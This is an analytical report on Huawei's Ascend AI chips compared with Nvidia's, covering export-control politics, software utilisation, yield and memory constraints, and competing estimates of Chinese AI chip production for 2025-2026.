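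Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* reports, citing Bloomberg, that officials considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market in order to "overwhelm" Huawei. They settled on a compromise that let China buy the H200 but not the newer Blackwell chips. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, told Bloomberg that the administration was committed to "the dominance of the American tech stack" without compromising national security. In the quoted remarks, he neither confirmed nor denied the assessment of Huawei.

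The public evidence for this account is one person's description of the officials' reasoning. The White House has not published the assessment, and the reports don't make clear whether officials tested the machines or compared specifications. Anyone who wanted to defend the H200 decision also had a reason to stress Huawei's strength. But the comparison of the machines is easy to check, and it is accurate for total 16-bit speed.

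The officials' production estimate of three million 910Cs looks much weaker. Bloomberg itself had reported that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's total for that year at 1.5 million AI chips. Even if the officials were right, three million 910Cs would amount to about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of what Epoch AI expected Nvidia to produce.

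John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, replied on 12 December in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Moolenaar accepted that the CloudMatrix outperforms the NVL72 but noted that it needs more than five times as many chips, and called total computing power "the single most decisive factor in advanced AI development". On that measure, Moolenaar wrote, China was far behind:

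- The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power.
- Huawei had relied on foreign-made parts for the 910C. After the Commerce Department's action against TSMC, it would have to make the chip at home, and it was "far from clear" that it could do so in quantity.
- Chip supply was so short that Beijing was reportedly rationing SMIC's capacity to favour Huawei.
- DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, was reportedly training its models on smuggled Nvidia chips.

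Most of the letter's evidence about Huawei's supply is sound, and it concerns the weaker half of the White House assessment. Some of the other evidence is less solid. The 75% figure comes from a study of where large AI computers are located, which is a poor guide to how many chips Huawei can make. Moolenaar also wrote that Huawei had been quick to present the 910C as a real competitor to Nvidia's chips, but he cites a Reuters story whose headline reports Huawei's chief executive as saying the U.S. is "exaggerating Huawei's AI chip achievements".

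On the day of the letter, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had backed the sales, cited news reports and said China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Sacks thought Beijing had worked out the American strategy and preferred domestic chips, and he was no longer sure the strategy would succeed.

China's refusal is poor evidence that Huawei had caught up. Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* reported that Chinese companies would buy H200s if both governments let them, and cited a Financial Times story that regulators were making buyers explain why domestic chips were inadequate. Regulators would not need such a rule if buyers already preferred Huawei. Axios also cited the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which found the 910C far behind the H200 in arithmetic speed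 and memory bandwidth. Beijing seems to have accepted worse chips for now to protect its own industry. That is a problem for Sacks's plan to win market share, whatever the size of the technical gap.

### Utilisation, CUDA and CANN

All the speeds so far are peaks, and no chip runs at its peak for long. Engineers measure the shortfall with utilisation, the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula for training:

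utilisation = tokens processed per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses for that token. Running the model forward takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The guide advises developers to aim for utilisation above 40%. Much of the unused capacity comes from chips waiting for one another, so utilisation usually falls as a job spreads over more chips.

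Software has a large effect on the result. It divides the model among the chips, schedules communication between them and supplies kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Nvidia's software for this is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN, first released in 2018. Epoch AI attributes much of CUDA's lead to Nvidia's long collaboration with leading AI companies. These companies run its chips near their limits and find bottlenecks, which Nvidia removes in the next version of its software or hardware.

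CANN was also first built for chips that are less convenient to program. Earlier Ascend chips apply each instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and programmers have to arrange their data to fit. CUDA lets a programmer write code for a single thread, and the chip runs that code in thousands of threads in parallel. Code written for one approach doesn't work with the other. The Ascend 950 adds hardware support for CUDA's approach, which takes up some chip area.

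Accounts of how hard it is to move a model to CANN differ sharply. Zuo and colleagues call the process "almost friction-free". But in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, a study from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Yu (2026) ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910s. Yu had to make twelve changes to Huawei's version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. One fault corrupted the model's internal state without any error message, and others crashed the service under sustained load. To get correct answers, Yu also had to switch off several features that would have made the service faster.

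Yu got both models working, and the one tested on standard benchmarks scored as well as it should have. The study covers one server and two unusually demanding models, and Yu did not repeat the work on Nvidia chips, where new models also cause trouble. But its detailed fault records make the study more convincing than Huawei's general assurance. Yu traces most of the problems to combinations of features that are routine on CUDA but that nobody had tested on CANN. When CANN has no ready-made kernel for an operation, it falls back on a slower method because it also lacks a compiler that can produce one while the model is being served.

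### Measured performance on Ascend chips

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports Huawei's results from training its own large model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is further training of a finished model. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei and Zhejiang University, tests new training software on several models and reports utilisation for two of them. For comparison, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a recent figure for Nvidia's B300.

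| Source | Model | Chips | Utilisation | Before tuning, or with other software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | 718 billion parameters, mixture of experts | about 6,000 Ascends | 30.0% | 18.9% |
| *SLAI T-Rex* | 1.6 trillion, mixture of experts | Ascend 910Cs | 34.2% | 11.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion, dense | 64 Ascend 910Cs | 48.0% | 35.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | 505 billion, mixture of experts | 384 Ascend 910Cs | 19.1% | – |
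| *Beam Model Technical Report* | activates part of its parameters per token | Nvidia B300s | 21% | – |

The 48% result is for a small dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token and is much easier to run efficiently. The large models reached between 19% and 34%. Nvidia's chips do not always do better. The Beam team got 21% on them in steady running, and 18% when it included the slow periods after restarts.

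Even at similar percentages of peak speed, Nvidia's chips perform far more operations per second. The B300s reached 21% of their peak of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 470 trillion per chip. Each 910C delivered about 135 trillion in the 505-billion-parameter test. That makes the B300 about 3.5 times as fast, but the ratio is only a rough guide because the tests involved different models and different teams. With the 34% from Shenzhen, the ratio would be about two.

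The percentages also depend on which peak figure a team divides by. Sun and colleagues used about 353 trillion operations a second for each of the 910C's two dies, or 706 trillion for the chip. If they had used the 800 trillion that Tom's Hardware lists, their 48% would drop to about 42% and their 19% to about 17%.

Every Ascend figure in the table comes from Huawei or from a Chinese institute working on Huawei's machines. Both benefit from good results, though they also published unflattering ones. In Shenzhen, communication took up 52% of the chips' working time before tuning. The kernels for DeepSeek's sparse attention, the step in which the model selects which earlier text to consult, took about a quarter of the remaining time and left the arithmetic units mostly idle. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept the matrix units busy more than 90% of the time. The chip's arithmetic hardware evidently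 works well when the software keeps it supplied with data.

According to an often-repeated estimate attributed to DeepSeek, a 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance in inference (running a finished model). The estimate circulated in early 2025 without a published test, so it is hard to tell which model or software it refers to.

Zuo and colleagues published a fuller comparison that June, using the DeepSeek-R1 model. Each 910C processed 5,655 prompt tokens a second and generated 1,943, about 90% of the H100's 6,288 and 2,172. The gap between 60% and 90% may reflect several months of tuning, and Huawei had a strong incentive to tune its own system. The H100 figures came from another team's published tests with SGLang, an open-source serving program, and the two set-ups differed in batch size and number format.

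Huawei's paper puts more emphasis on a different measure, tokens per second divided by the chip's peak speed. On this measure, the 910C beats the H100 by 1.29 to 1.10 when generating text. Dividing by peak speed favors the slower chip, because memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can generate text. A customer who pays for tokens would care about tokens per second without that division.

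Software can also greatly change Nvidia's results. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. A comparison between Ascend and Nvidia chips may therefore reflect the effort each team put into its software as much as the chips themselves.

Training has been harder for Huawei than inference. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. *Pangu Ultra MoE* shows that Huawei could train a large model on thousands of its own chips at about that time. Huawei may have succeeded because it could design Pangu around the Ascend, while DeepSeek brought a model and methods that it had developed on Nvidia chips.

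By mid-2026, models developed outside Huawei were running better on its chips. The Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). But post-training normally takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) wrote that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but still struggling with training.

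Utilisation can be added to the production gap with one more factor:

gap in work done = gap in peak computing power × Nvidia's utilisation ÷ Huawei's utilisation

If Nvidia's customers averaged 40% and Huawei's 30%, the 26-fold gap in Epoch AI's 2026 estimates would become 35-fold. If both averaged 30%, it would not change. Most specialists expect the correction to favour Nvidia, but its size is less certain than its direction because nobody has published averages for either company's customers.

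### Whether scarcity will improve CANN

Epoch AI describes how the export controls may help Huawei close the software gap. Chinese developers who cannot buy enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to get more from each Ascend. As they move their models to Ascend, they find faults in CANN that Huawei can fix, and Huawei can design its next chips around what it learns. Better chips and software then attract more developers. Chinese companies also publish more of their work than American ones, so one team's improvement can spread quickly.

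Several events of 2026 fit this account. The Shenzhen team nearly tripled its utilisation in post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, partly by building an AI agent to write faster kernels. On 30 September DeepSeek released programming tools for Ascend, including computation and communication libraries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei To Develop Chip Programming Tools* (2026). DeepSeek also reportedly plans to train its V5 model mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If that succeeds, it would be much stronger evidence than any result so far, because it would show that a leading outside developer could do its main training run on Huawei's chips.

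Analysts disagree about how far the process has gone. Epoch AI judged in 2026 that CANN was still years behind CUDA and that Chinese developers still chose Nvidia's chips when they could get them. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, called Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature" in October and expected DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They had more recent evidence, having run their own tests on a 950PR and examined DeepSeek's new tools. But DeepSeek has some of the best kernel programmers in China, and its tools may make Ascend chips practical for DeepSeek well before an ordinary company can use the chips without the kind of repairs Yu had to make.

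Better software can also close only part of the gap. A team that raised its utilisation from 30% to 60%, well above any result in the table, would double the work it got from each chip. But the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4 bits, so it would still do more than three times as much work per chip if Nvidia's utilisation stayed at 30%.

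## How many AI chips Huawei can make

Better software gets more work out of each Ascend chip, but Huawei's total computing power also depends on how many chips it can make. Published figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to 1.5 million, partly because people count different things and partly because they actually disagree.

### The counts for 2025

The US government gave the lowest figure. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress on 12 June 2025 that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). McGuire reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. TechPowerUp, citing the Financial Times, described a plan to make 400,000, made up of 100,000 of the 910C, which has two logic dies, and 300,000 of the older 910B, which has one.

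Other sources gave about twice as many. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs, according to TrendForce (2025). Mizuho Securities forecast 700,000 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) counted 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs. After the year ended, the market research firm IDC put Huawei's shipments at about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

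Two more sources give figures for both dies and chips. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, gives 300,000 910Cs and up to a million dies. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis estimates as many as 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips.

| Source | Date | Figure for 2025 | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, in TechPowerUp | early 2025 | 400,000 | chips planned |
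| Wall Street Journal, in TrendForce | April 2025 | over 800,000 | chips delivered |
| Mizuho, in TechNode | May 2025 | 700,000 | chips shipped |
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | 200,000 | chips, as capacity |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, in McGuire | December 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | chips |
| SemiAnalysis, as McGuire reports it | December 2025 | 1.5 million; 200,000–300,000 | dies; finished chips |
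| Patel and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | September 2025 | 805,000 | chips shipped |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | 300,000; up to 1 million | 910Cs; dies for all Ascends |
| IDC, in The Decoder | 2026 | 812,000 | cards shipped |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | chips produced |

McGuire's version of the SemiAnalysis estimate doesn't match the original article. Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips for 2026, when they expected Huawei to have only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For 2025, they expected SMIC to make enough silicon for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, some of which Huawei could not finish for lack of memory. McGuire seems to have paired the 2026 chip forecast with the 2025 silicon figure. He also described his high case for 2025, 800,000 chips, as double the highest public estimates, although the Wall Street Journal and SemiAnalysis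 had already published numbers that high.

Bloomberg's figures conflict less with the others than they appear to. If Huawei made 300,000 910Cs, it used 600,000 dies. The remaining 400,000 dies would be enough for 400,000 910Bs, for a total of 700,000 chips, the same as Mizuho's forecast. But Bloomberg gave no number for the 910B, and its count of dies includes some that Huawei already had in stock.

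Kessler may also have been counting only chips made from new Chinese dies. His exact words, in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, were that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Huawei held a large stock of dies from TSMC, so it could ship more chips than Chinese factories could make dies for. On this reading, 200,000 would be compatible with shipments of 800,000. Kessler didn't say that he meant this, and Patel and colleagues took 200,000 as an ordinary count of chips and called it "significantly off the mark".

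The remaining disagreement is mainly about the 910C. Bloomberg's sources put production at 300,000, while SemiAnalysis puts it at 653,000. Each 910C contains two 910B dies, so this gap matters more for computing power than a similar gap for the 910B would.

The best-supported total is 800,000. But the sources behind it are not all independent, since Epoch AI's methodology says that it bases its Huawei volumes on outside analysts' estimates. IDC's count is probably the most useful check because IDC compiled it after the year ended.

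### From wafers to working dies

An analyst who has no shipment data can build the count from the factory upwards. Each finished Ascend needs two working logic dies (one for the 910B), a set of memory and a successful packaging step:

packages Huawei can start = the smaller of (working logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

finished chips = packages started × packaging yield

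The number of working dies depends heavily on their size, because fewer large dies fit on a wafer and a smaller share of them work. In Epoch AI's example of the Kirin 9020 phone chip, 70% of the 137-square-millimetre dies work. An 800-square-millimetre die has almost six times the area, so with the same risk of a defect per square millimetre, only about 12% would work.

The table applies that defect rate to the Ascend dies. It estimates the number of dies per 300-millimetre wafer with a standard formula, which divides the wafer's area by the die's and subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge.

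| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Share that work | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the size limit | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

At this defect rate, one wafer provides the logic for about 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. The 950 has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C, as McGuire pointed out, but SMIC would get more than twice as much TPP from each wafer by making the 950. The table also suggests why SMIC has given so much of its advanced capacity to phone chips. Patel and colleagues say small mobile processors make better business sense while yields are poor.

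SMIC doesn't publish its real yields. The Financial Times reported that Huawei's yield had doubled from 20% to 40% within a year, with a target of 60%, while Mizuho estimated about 30% for the 910C. The accounts of these reports don't make clear whether the percentages refer to dies or to finished chips. If 40% of the 910C's dies worked, the same formula would give a yield of 58% for the 950's smaller dies, and each wafer would provide about 60% more working 950 dies than the table shows.

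### A worked example

Suppose SMIC spends 5,000 wafers a month on the Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM:

- 5,000 wafers × 12 months = 60,000 wafers
- 60,000 × 143 dies = 8.6 million dies
- 8.6 million × 35% = 3 million working dies
- 3 million ÷ 2 = enough logic for 1.5 million chips
- 1.5 million × 80% = 1.2 million finished chips

The 80% is the packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes.

This result holds only if Huawei has enough memory. The 96 GB version of the 950DT uses four stacks of HBM, so 1.5 million packages need 6 million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. With that supply, Huawei could start 500,000 packages and finish 400,000 chips, leaving two million working logic dies unused. More wafers or a better logic yield would only add to the unused dies.

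The 5,000 wafers a month in the example would use a twelfth of SMIC's advanced capacity on SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2026, and a quarter on a lower figure implied by Tom's Hardware. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call this conservative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to increase 7- and 5-nanometre capacity fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000.

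(Patel and colleagues also write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". They probably meant per year, since 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if every one works.)

Huawei's output in a given year also differs from its capacity that year because chips take months to make. According to Tom's Hardware, J.P. Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 therefore come mostly from wafers that SMIC started between May 2025 and April 2026. When capacity is growing quickly, an analyst who multiplies this year's wafers by the yield will overestimate this year's chips.

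### The stocks from TSMC and Samsung

Two stocks of foreign parts make the record of 2024 and 2025 a poor guide to what China can manufacture.

Huawei obtained logic dies that TSMC made for it through an intermediary. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, put the number at more than 2 million, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Patel and colleagues later put it at more than 2.9 million. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that CSIS expected its 2 million dies to make about 750,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million chips, and CSIS's figure implies that a quarter of the dies would not end up in finished chips.

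The 750,000 figure is the total Huawei could make from a stock, however long that took, but it is easy to mistake for annual output.

Huawei's shipment totals alone don't reveal how much SMIC contributed, because Huawei also had a large stock of TSMC dies. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. Those chips contain roughly 2 million dies, and making them would have taken about 2.5 million at an 80% packaging yield. If all 2.9 million TSMC dies worked, they could have supplied them all. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC did make Ascend dies in those years, and they expected the TSMC stock to last until about mid-2026.

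The other stock is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it before the American export controls of December 2024 took full effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance deadline. A 910C uses eight 16 GB stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

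Epoch AI estimates what Huawei had left at the start of 2026 by subtraction:

- Huawei's share of the stock: 13 million stacks × 16 GB × 80% = 166 million GB
- Used in late 2024 and 2025: (300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB) ÷ 80% packaging yield = 122 million GB
- Left over: about 45 million GB, enough for 280,000 finished 910Cs

This estimate is sensitive to its inputs because it is a small difference between two large numbers. The remainder would be enough for only 150,000 chips if Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of the assumed 80%, and for 410,000 if it received 90%. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year.

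### Why memory is the limit

Patel and colleagues estimate that CXMT is only a couple of years behind the leading companies in DDR5, the current standard memory for computers, with capacity of somewhat more than 250,000 wafers a month. HBM takes more steps to make. The manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through each memory die, fills them with metal, grinds the dies thin, and then stacks and joins eight or more of them. One bad die or faulty joint can ruin the stack. In 2025 CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary memory lines to HBM.

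Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM: 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In these estimates, CXMT reaches the 30,000 rate only in December 2026. Epoch AI also allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished Ascend, so wafers that CXMT starts after July add nothing to the year's total. Accounting for the gradual increase and the delay reduces Epoch AI's estimate of the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 from nearly a million to about 240,000.

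In the same model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and 11 times as much in 2028. The ratio falls because CXMT starts with almost no output and Epoch AI expects the company's yields to improve.

There is also evidence for the memory shortage that doesn't depend on anyone's model. In the trade talks of 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, according to Patel and colleagues, and did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines. A government usually asks for what it needs most. Prices point the same way. In September 2026 Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, which was 20% to 50% higher than two months earlier. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, puts the increase down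 to the soaring cost of HBM. (The new price is almost double the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. At $37,000, Nvidia's B300 would offer about six times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and nearly twice as much memory bandwidth.)

Patel and colleagues went further and forecast that SMIC's logic capacity would no longer limit Ascend production after the end of 2025. They calculated that Huawei could build more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every advanced logic die China could make, but about 300,000 if it had only Chinese-made HBM.

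Epoch AI's forecast is plausible, but it depends on how much capacity SMIC has. At the yields in the table above, the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would take about 11,000 wafers a month if SMIC supplied all the logic. That is less than a fifth of the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis forecasts, but more than half of the 20,000 implied by the expansion plan. SMIC also has to serve phone makers and other AI chip designers. Bloomberg's sources described yields as underwhelming in 2025 and blamed the shortage of 910Cs partly on the difficulty of packaging two dies together. Epoch AI assumes that memory is the limit through 2028 and notes that its figures would be upper bounds if logic or packaging turned out to be scarcer.

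Huawei may also get more logic chips from its own factories. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei owns and runs several new plants whose combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports two plants dedicated to Huawei, but says their ownership is unclear. The extra logic chips wouldn't help much until Huawei had more memory.

### The counts for 2026

| Source | Date | Figure for 2026 | Unit |
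|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs, with Chinese HBM only |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | 600,000; up to 1.6 million | 910Cs; dies for all Ascends |
| McGuire | December 2025 | 1 million; 2 million | chips, in his median and high cases |
| Tom's Hardware | 2026 | 750,000 | 950PRs only, as a target |
| Wall Street Journal, in Epoch AI | cited in 2026 | 1.5 million | chips Huawei expects to ship |
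| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | chips, as a median estimate |

Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million counts dies, so it isn't comparable to the two figures of 1.5 million, which count chips. Its sources expected Huawei to make 600,000 of its 910C chips, with two dies each, and 100,000 of a newer chip with four dies each, for a total of 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI's figure is at least five times as high as SemiAnalysis's, and the difference has little to do with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI divides its 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

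| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably similar to the LPDDR in phones |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM left over from 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are close to SemiAnalysis's forecast of 250,000 to 300,000. The rest of the difference comes from sources of memory that Patel and colleagues left out. They expected the foreign stock to be gone, assumed no smuggling and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei has since designed the 950PR around slower memory and sells it for prefill, the part of the work least affected by low bandwidth. The 950PR has the same amount of memory as the 910C, 128 GB, but half the bandwidth.

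Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will nearly double from 2025 to 2026, but all of the growth comes from the 950PR. The number of Ascends with HBM falls slightly, from about 800,000 to 750,000, and more than half of the 2026 chips with HBM are 910Cs that use up the old stock of HBM. To make as many chips with HBM in 2027, Huawei will need about 2.3 times as much HBM from CXMT, XMC and smugglers as it got from them in 2026, even if each chip uses no more than the 96 GB version does now.

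Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggling "highly speculative". It treats unusually high revenue at two memory distributors as sales of HBM to China, converts the money into gigabytes at an assumed $15 each, and assigns 80% to Huawei. Smuggled memory accounts for the 80,000 950DTs and also for 150,000 of the 910Cs, because it let Huawei save some of its older stock in 2025. Without smuggled memory, the total would be about 1.27 million, so the conclusion that Huawei makes somewhat more than a million chips doesn't depend on the smuggling estimate.

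The total depends much more on the 950PR, because half of Epoch AI's figure is a production target that Tom's Hardware attributes to Huawei. The Wall Street Journal also reported what Huawei expects, so its agreement with Epoch AI is weaker confirmation than it seems. If Huawei missed the target and made only 500,000 950PRs, the total would be 1.25 million.

The number of 950DTs is doubtful too. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as 25 November 2026. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without disclosing who made it. Huawei would need about 1.2 million HBM stacks to produce 240,000 finished 950DTs, allowing for packaging losses. Either CXMT and XMC delivered that many late in the year, or Huawei made fewer 950DTs, or more of the memory came from elsewhere.

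### Cambricon and the other Chinese designers

Huawei made about half of China's AI chips in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million cards from all Chinese vendors:

- Huawei: 812,000
- T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit: 265,000
- Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit: 116,000
- Cambricon, an independent Beijing company: 116,000
- All others: about 340,000

Most of the other designers' chips are less powerful than Huawei's, so their share of computing power is smaller than their share of cards. McGuire reports that Cambricon's best chip in late 2025, the Siyuan 590, had 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 from 2020, and that the company hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026. Cambricon's output is easier to check than Huawei's because its annual report gives the number of units it made and sold across all its products. Epoch AI bases its estimate on those figures.

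The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES forecast that Chinese vendors would ship 2.12 million high-end AI accelerators for data centres in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, with Huawei holding more than half the market. The growth rate implies about 900,000 in 2025, far below IDC's 1.65 million. DIGITIMES counts only "high-end" chips, which probably explains most of the difference, so comparing its 2026 forecast with IDC's 2025 count would give a misleading rate of production growth.

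The smaller companies face the same shortage as Huawei. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30% over the summer of 2026, and the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. They also compete with Huawei for the same memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as its rivals expand. While HBM is the limit, Huawei can't use a stack that goes to Cambricon, so adding up every company's production targets will overstate how many chips with HBM China can make.

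## Total computing power made in China and available to it

To add up the computing power of the 1.5 million chips that it expects Huawei to make in 2026, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second:

| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents each | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 1.07 million | about 0.5 | 540,000 |
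| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | about 0.8 | 340,000 |
| All | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, an average of 3.9 per chip. By this measure, Huawei produces 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia. The share rises to 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei.

The 910C's value needs checking, because the chip has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers. Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds for it instead, dividing by the H100's 989 trillion operations a second. Sources disagree about the 910C's speed:

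- 800 trillion, in Tom's Hardware's listing, gives 0.81 H100-equivalents.
- 752 trillion, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, gives 0.76.
- 706 trillion, the peak that Sun and colleagues used, gives 0.71.

The chip's 8-bit integer speed, about 1,500 trillion operations a second, also gives 0.76. Across this range, Huawei's total is 850,000 to 890,000, and its share is 3.7% to 3.9%. A stricter comparison would use 8-bit floating-point speed for both chips, which would count the 910C as 0.4 of an H100 and lower Huawei's share to 3.1%.

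The number of 950PRs matters more than any of this. They supply 43% of the computing power in Epoch AI's total, but the figure of 750,000 is a production target. If Huawei made only 500,000, its share would fall to 3.3%. To reach even a tenth of Nvidia's output, it would have to make 2.8 million Ascend 950s on top of the 1.07 million.

### McGuire's two cases

McGuire made a similar calculation in December 2025 with two sets of assumptions about Huawei, a median case and a high case in which every number is doubled.

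| Year | Huawei, median case | Huawei, high case | Nvidia | Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power (median; high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 910Cs | 800,000 910Cs | 4.5 million chips | under 3%; 5% |
| 2026 | 500,000 910Cs and 500,000 950s | 1 million of each | 6.75 million | about 2%; 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million 950s | 4 million 950s | 10.1 million | 1%; 2% |

Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share falls by more than half. This is partly because the 950 scores lower than the 910C, so five times as many chips provide only about three times the computing power. McGuire also assumed that Nvidia would release a faster chip every year, and that each new chip would make up 20% of Nvidia's production in its first year and 80% in its second.

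Nobody outside Huawei knows how many chips it makes, and a critic could dismiss a calculation based on any one number. In the high case, McGuire therefore gave Huawei more chips than he thought the evidence supported. If Huawei remains far behind even then, the dispute over its real output doesn't affect the conclusion. By his calculation, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

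This kind of argument works only if the other assumptions don't err in the opposite direction. McGuire called his figures for Nvidia relatively conservative because he assumed growth of 50% a year, slower than the doubling Huang described for 2025. But Epoch AI later put Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million chips, below McGuire's 6.75 million. McGuire wrote that three million H200s would equal about 9% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. Since an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, this implies that Nvidia would make about 33 million H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 23 million.

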